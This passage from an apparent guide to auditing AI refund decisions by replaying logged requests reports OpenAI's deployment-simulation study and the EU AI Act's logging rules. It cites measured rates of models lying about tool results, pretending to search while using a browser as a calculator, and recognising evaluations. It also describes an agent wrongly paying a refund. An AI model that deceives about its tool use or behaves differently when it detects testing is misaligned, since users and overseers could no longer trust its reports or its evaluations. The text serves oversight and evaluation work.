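4. Compare the logged decisions, the unchanged re-runs and the converted re-runs.
5. Trace each changed decision to the stage that caused it.

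The store should sample each channel separately because some channels are rare. Suppose it logs 30,000 messages, 9,000 forms and 1,000 table rows in a month. A random sample of 600 from the whole log would include only about 15 table rows. The store should take 300 requests from each channel, then weight the results by each channel's share of the log to get an overall figure.

An unchanged re-run has to reproduce everything the model received. If the request was one row in a table of 25, the re-run needs the same 24 other rows in the same order. Converting that row to a message changes its layout and also removes the other rows, so the auditor should also run the row in a one-row table. Comparing the results from the full table and the one-row table measures the effect of the other rows, and comparing the results from the one-row table and the message measures the effect of the layout.

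The converted versions need the same checks as pairs built from scratch, including the round trip and the list of exceptions. These checks are harder with real messages because customers mention things that no form has a field for.

Suppose the store replays 300 messages, converts them to form fields, and gets these results:

| Comparison | Different decisions | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Two unchanged re-runs | 9 (3%) | Ordinary variation |
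| Two converted re-runs | 15 (5%) | Ordinary variation |
| Unchanged and converted re-runs | 24 (8%) | Ordinary variation and format |
| Logged decisions and unchanged re-runs | 30 (10%) | Ordinary variation, changes since the request, and faults in the replay |
| Logged decisions and converted re-runs | 42 (14%) | All of these |

The excess flip rate between the formats is 4 percentage points. If the store had skipped the unchanged re-runs and compared the converted ones with its log, it would have found a 14% difference and probably blamed the form for most of it. The logged decisions and the unchanged re-runs differ by 10%, which is more than ordinary variation, so the store should find out why the replayed system differs from the original before it relies on the other results.

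The store can trace a changed decision by swapping intermediate results between the two versions. Suppose the model reliably approves a request as a form and denies it as a message, and the parser found no playing time in the message. The store puts the record from the form into the message's prompt template and runs the model again. If the model now approves, the missing playing time caused the denial. If it still denies, the cause is probably the template. The store can check the last stages with playback, by running the stored answers through the program that extracts decisions.

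Tracing is harder when an agent takes several steps. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that looks up an order, decides to pay a refund it shouldn't, pays it, and writes a polite confirmation. The mistake is in the decision, one step before the payment. Shah's method goes back to each step, has the model choose again from that point many times, and measures how often the outcome changes.

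Making a new choice at an early step also re-runs every later step, so a harmless early step can seem to matter. The method therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new choice still changes the outcome by more than chance. In a simulated three-step run with a known cause, it identified the right step. The paper also describes a second method for failures that require two mistakes together. In a simulated case, this method divided the blame almost equally between the two mistakes. Neither method has a reported accuracy on real failures.

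### OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations

OpenAI has replayed logged requests on a much larger scale to predict, before releasing a new model, how it will behave. It calls this method Deployment Simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the results of a tool. The team used the share of replies with each behaviour as its forecast and compared that with real traffic after the release.

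OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. For types of disallowed content whose rate changed by at least that factor between models, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of the 13.

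The results for GPT-5.4 were mixed. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate for the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

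Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 21 times too low, and assuming the previous model's rate would have been much closer. Across all 20 behaviours, the replay beat that assumption on 11, but its average score was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot, but a developer can't know in advance which ones those will be.

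The team registered its first forecasts before the release. It then improved the method and registered new forecasts after the release, but before looking at the real results.

Williams and colleagues used a same-model control to find the main source of the large errors. They had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment and compared the rates with those of its original replies. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any difference beyond chance had to come from the replay. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to those conversations with its replies to conversations from GPT-5.2 to isolate the effect of changes in what users asked. With a perfect replay, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the cause was a difference between the software it used to generate replies and ChatGPT's, which it has since fixed.

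The unchanged re-run in the refund audit is the same kind of control. The audit needs one because even OpenAI, which runs the model, didn't reproduce its own system closely enough for some behaviours. But OpenAI's control compares overall rates, which can hide changes in individual replies.

### Replayed requests rarely look like tests

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation. It labelled as evaluations:

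- 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of ordinary evaluations
- 5.38% of those from real conversations
- 5.12% of those from replayed conversations

The model's reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In its reasoning while working, the model mentioned being tested for alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests.

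This is a good reason to replay real refund requests as well as testing pairs built from templates. Converted re-runs may not share this advantage, however, because a program that turns messages into forms could produce forms that no customer would submit. To check, the store could mix converted forms with real ones and ask a model which are tests. If the model labels converted forms as tests more often than real ones, the conversion needs work.

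### Simulated tools and public conversations

Replaying an agent is harder because it acts on files, websites and other systems that have changed since the request was logged. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to imitate the tools' responses in a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff.

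They measured realism by showing a judge model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asking which was real. At first, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with these tools, the rates of unwanted behaviour were close to the real rates.

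Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so the team also tried WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. They were right about which of two models would show more of a behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that WildChat worked much worse for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. Around two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contained few long tasks. An outside auditor of the refund store would have a similar problem, because public chats contain few refund forms and spreadsheets.

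These experiments compare different models on the same requests, so they don't measure the effect of format. The main study also left out API traffic and conversations with file attachments, where most structured requests arrive. An auditor could adapt OpenAI's method by having one model answer each logged request in two formats, but the published results don't show how many decisions would change.

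### What a replay can't reproduce

Facts outside the prompt may have changed since the original request. The customer in the refund example asked 9 days after buying the game. If the store replays the request two months later and its program counts the days from the purchase to the current date, the customer falls far outside the 14-day window. The replay has to use the original date, the original policy and the logged playing time.

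A replay must also avoid real effects, such as paying a refund again. NovaFabric's September release sorts tools by how much they can change, from those that only read data to those that act on outside systems. If a tool exceeds the permitted level, the replay uses a harmless imitation instead.

Redaction, the removal of personal or secret information, can change the facts of a request. A filter that replaces every date with "[DATE]" removes the purchase date that the policy depends on. Three of NovaFabric's early redaction rules matched text by length alone and destroyed 3 of 9 harmless strings in a test. The store can replace names and account numbers with invented ones of the same type, using the same replacements in both formats. It should also redact requests before the unchanged re-runs, so that redaction affects both sides of the format comparison. If a redacted request gets a different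 decision from the one in the log, redaction is one possible cause.

Privacy also limits which requests the store can use. OpenAI replayed conversations only from users who let it use their data to improve models, removed identifying details automatically, and published only overall rates. Customers who opt out may write different kinds of requests, so a sample without them may not represent all customers. The log can also lack requests that never reached the model, such as a spreadsheet that failed to upload.

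Rare failures need other tests. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The store's sample of 300 requests per channel is far smaller, so it may contain few close cases. The store should therefore add more logged requests from customers near the two-hour limit.

Finally, if the provider has changed or withdrawn the model, the store can't find out how the old model would have decided a converted request. It can still test the current model, because the unchanged and converted re-runs both use it.

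### What the EU AI Act requires

Some operators will soon have a legal duty to keep logs. Under *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and let organisations that use it monitor its operation.

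The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028. The first date would probably apply to a lender's loan model, but an ordinary refund assistant probably isn't high-risk.

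The duty to record events under Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't require logs that can be replayed. For most systems, the article doesn't specify which fields to log, so a lender could record each decision and its time without keeping the original application or the full prompt. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even detailed logs of inputs, outputs and model versions are not enough when people and AI work together, because failures can come from unclear roles or poor oversight. If a clerk reviews the model's refund decisions, the log should therefore also include what the clerk saw and changed.
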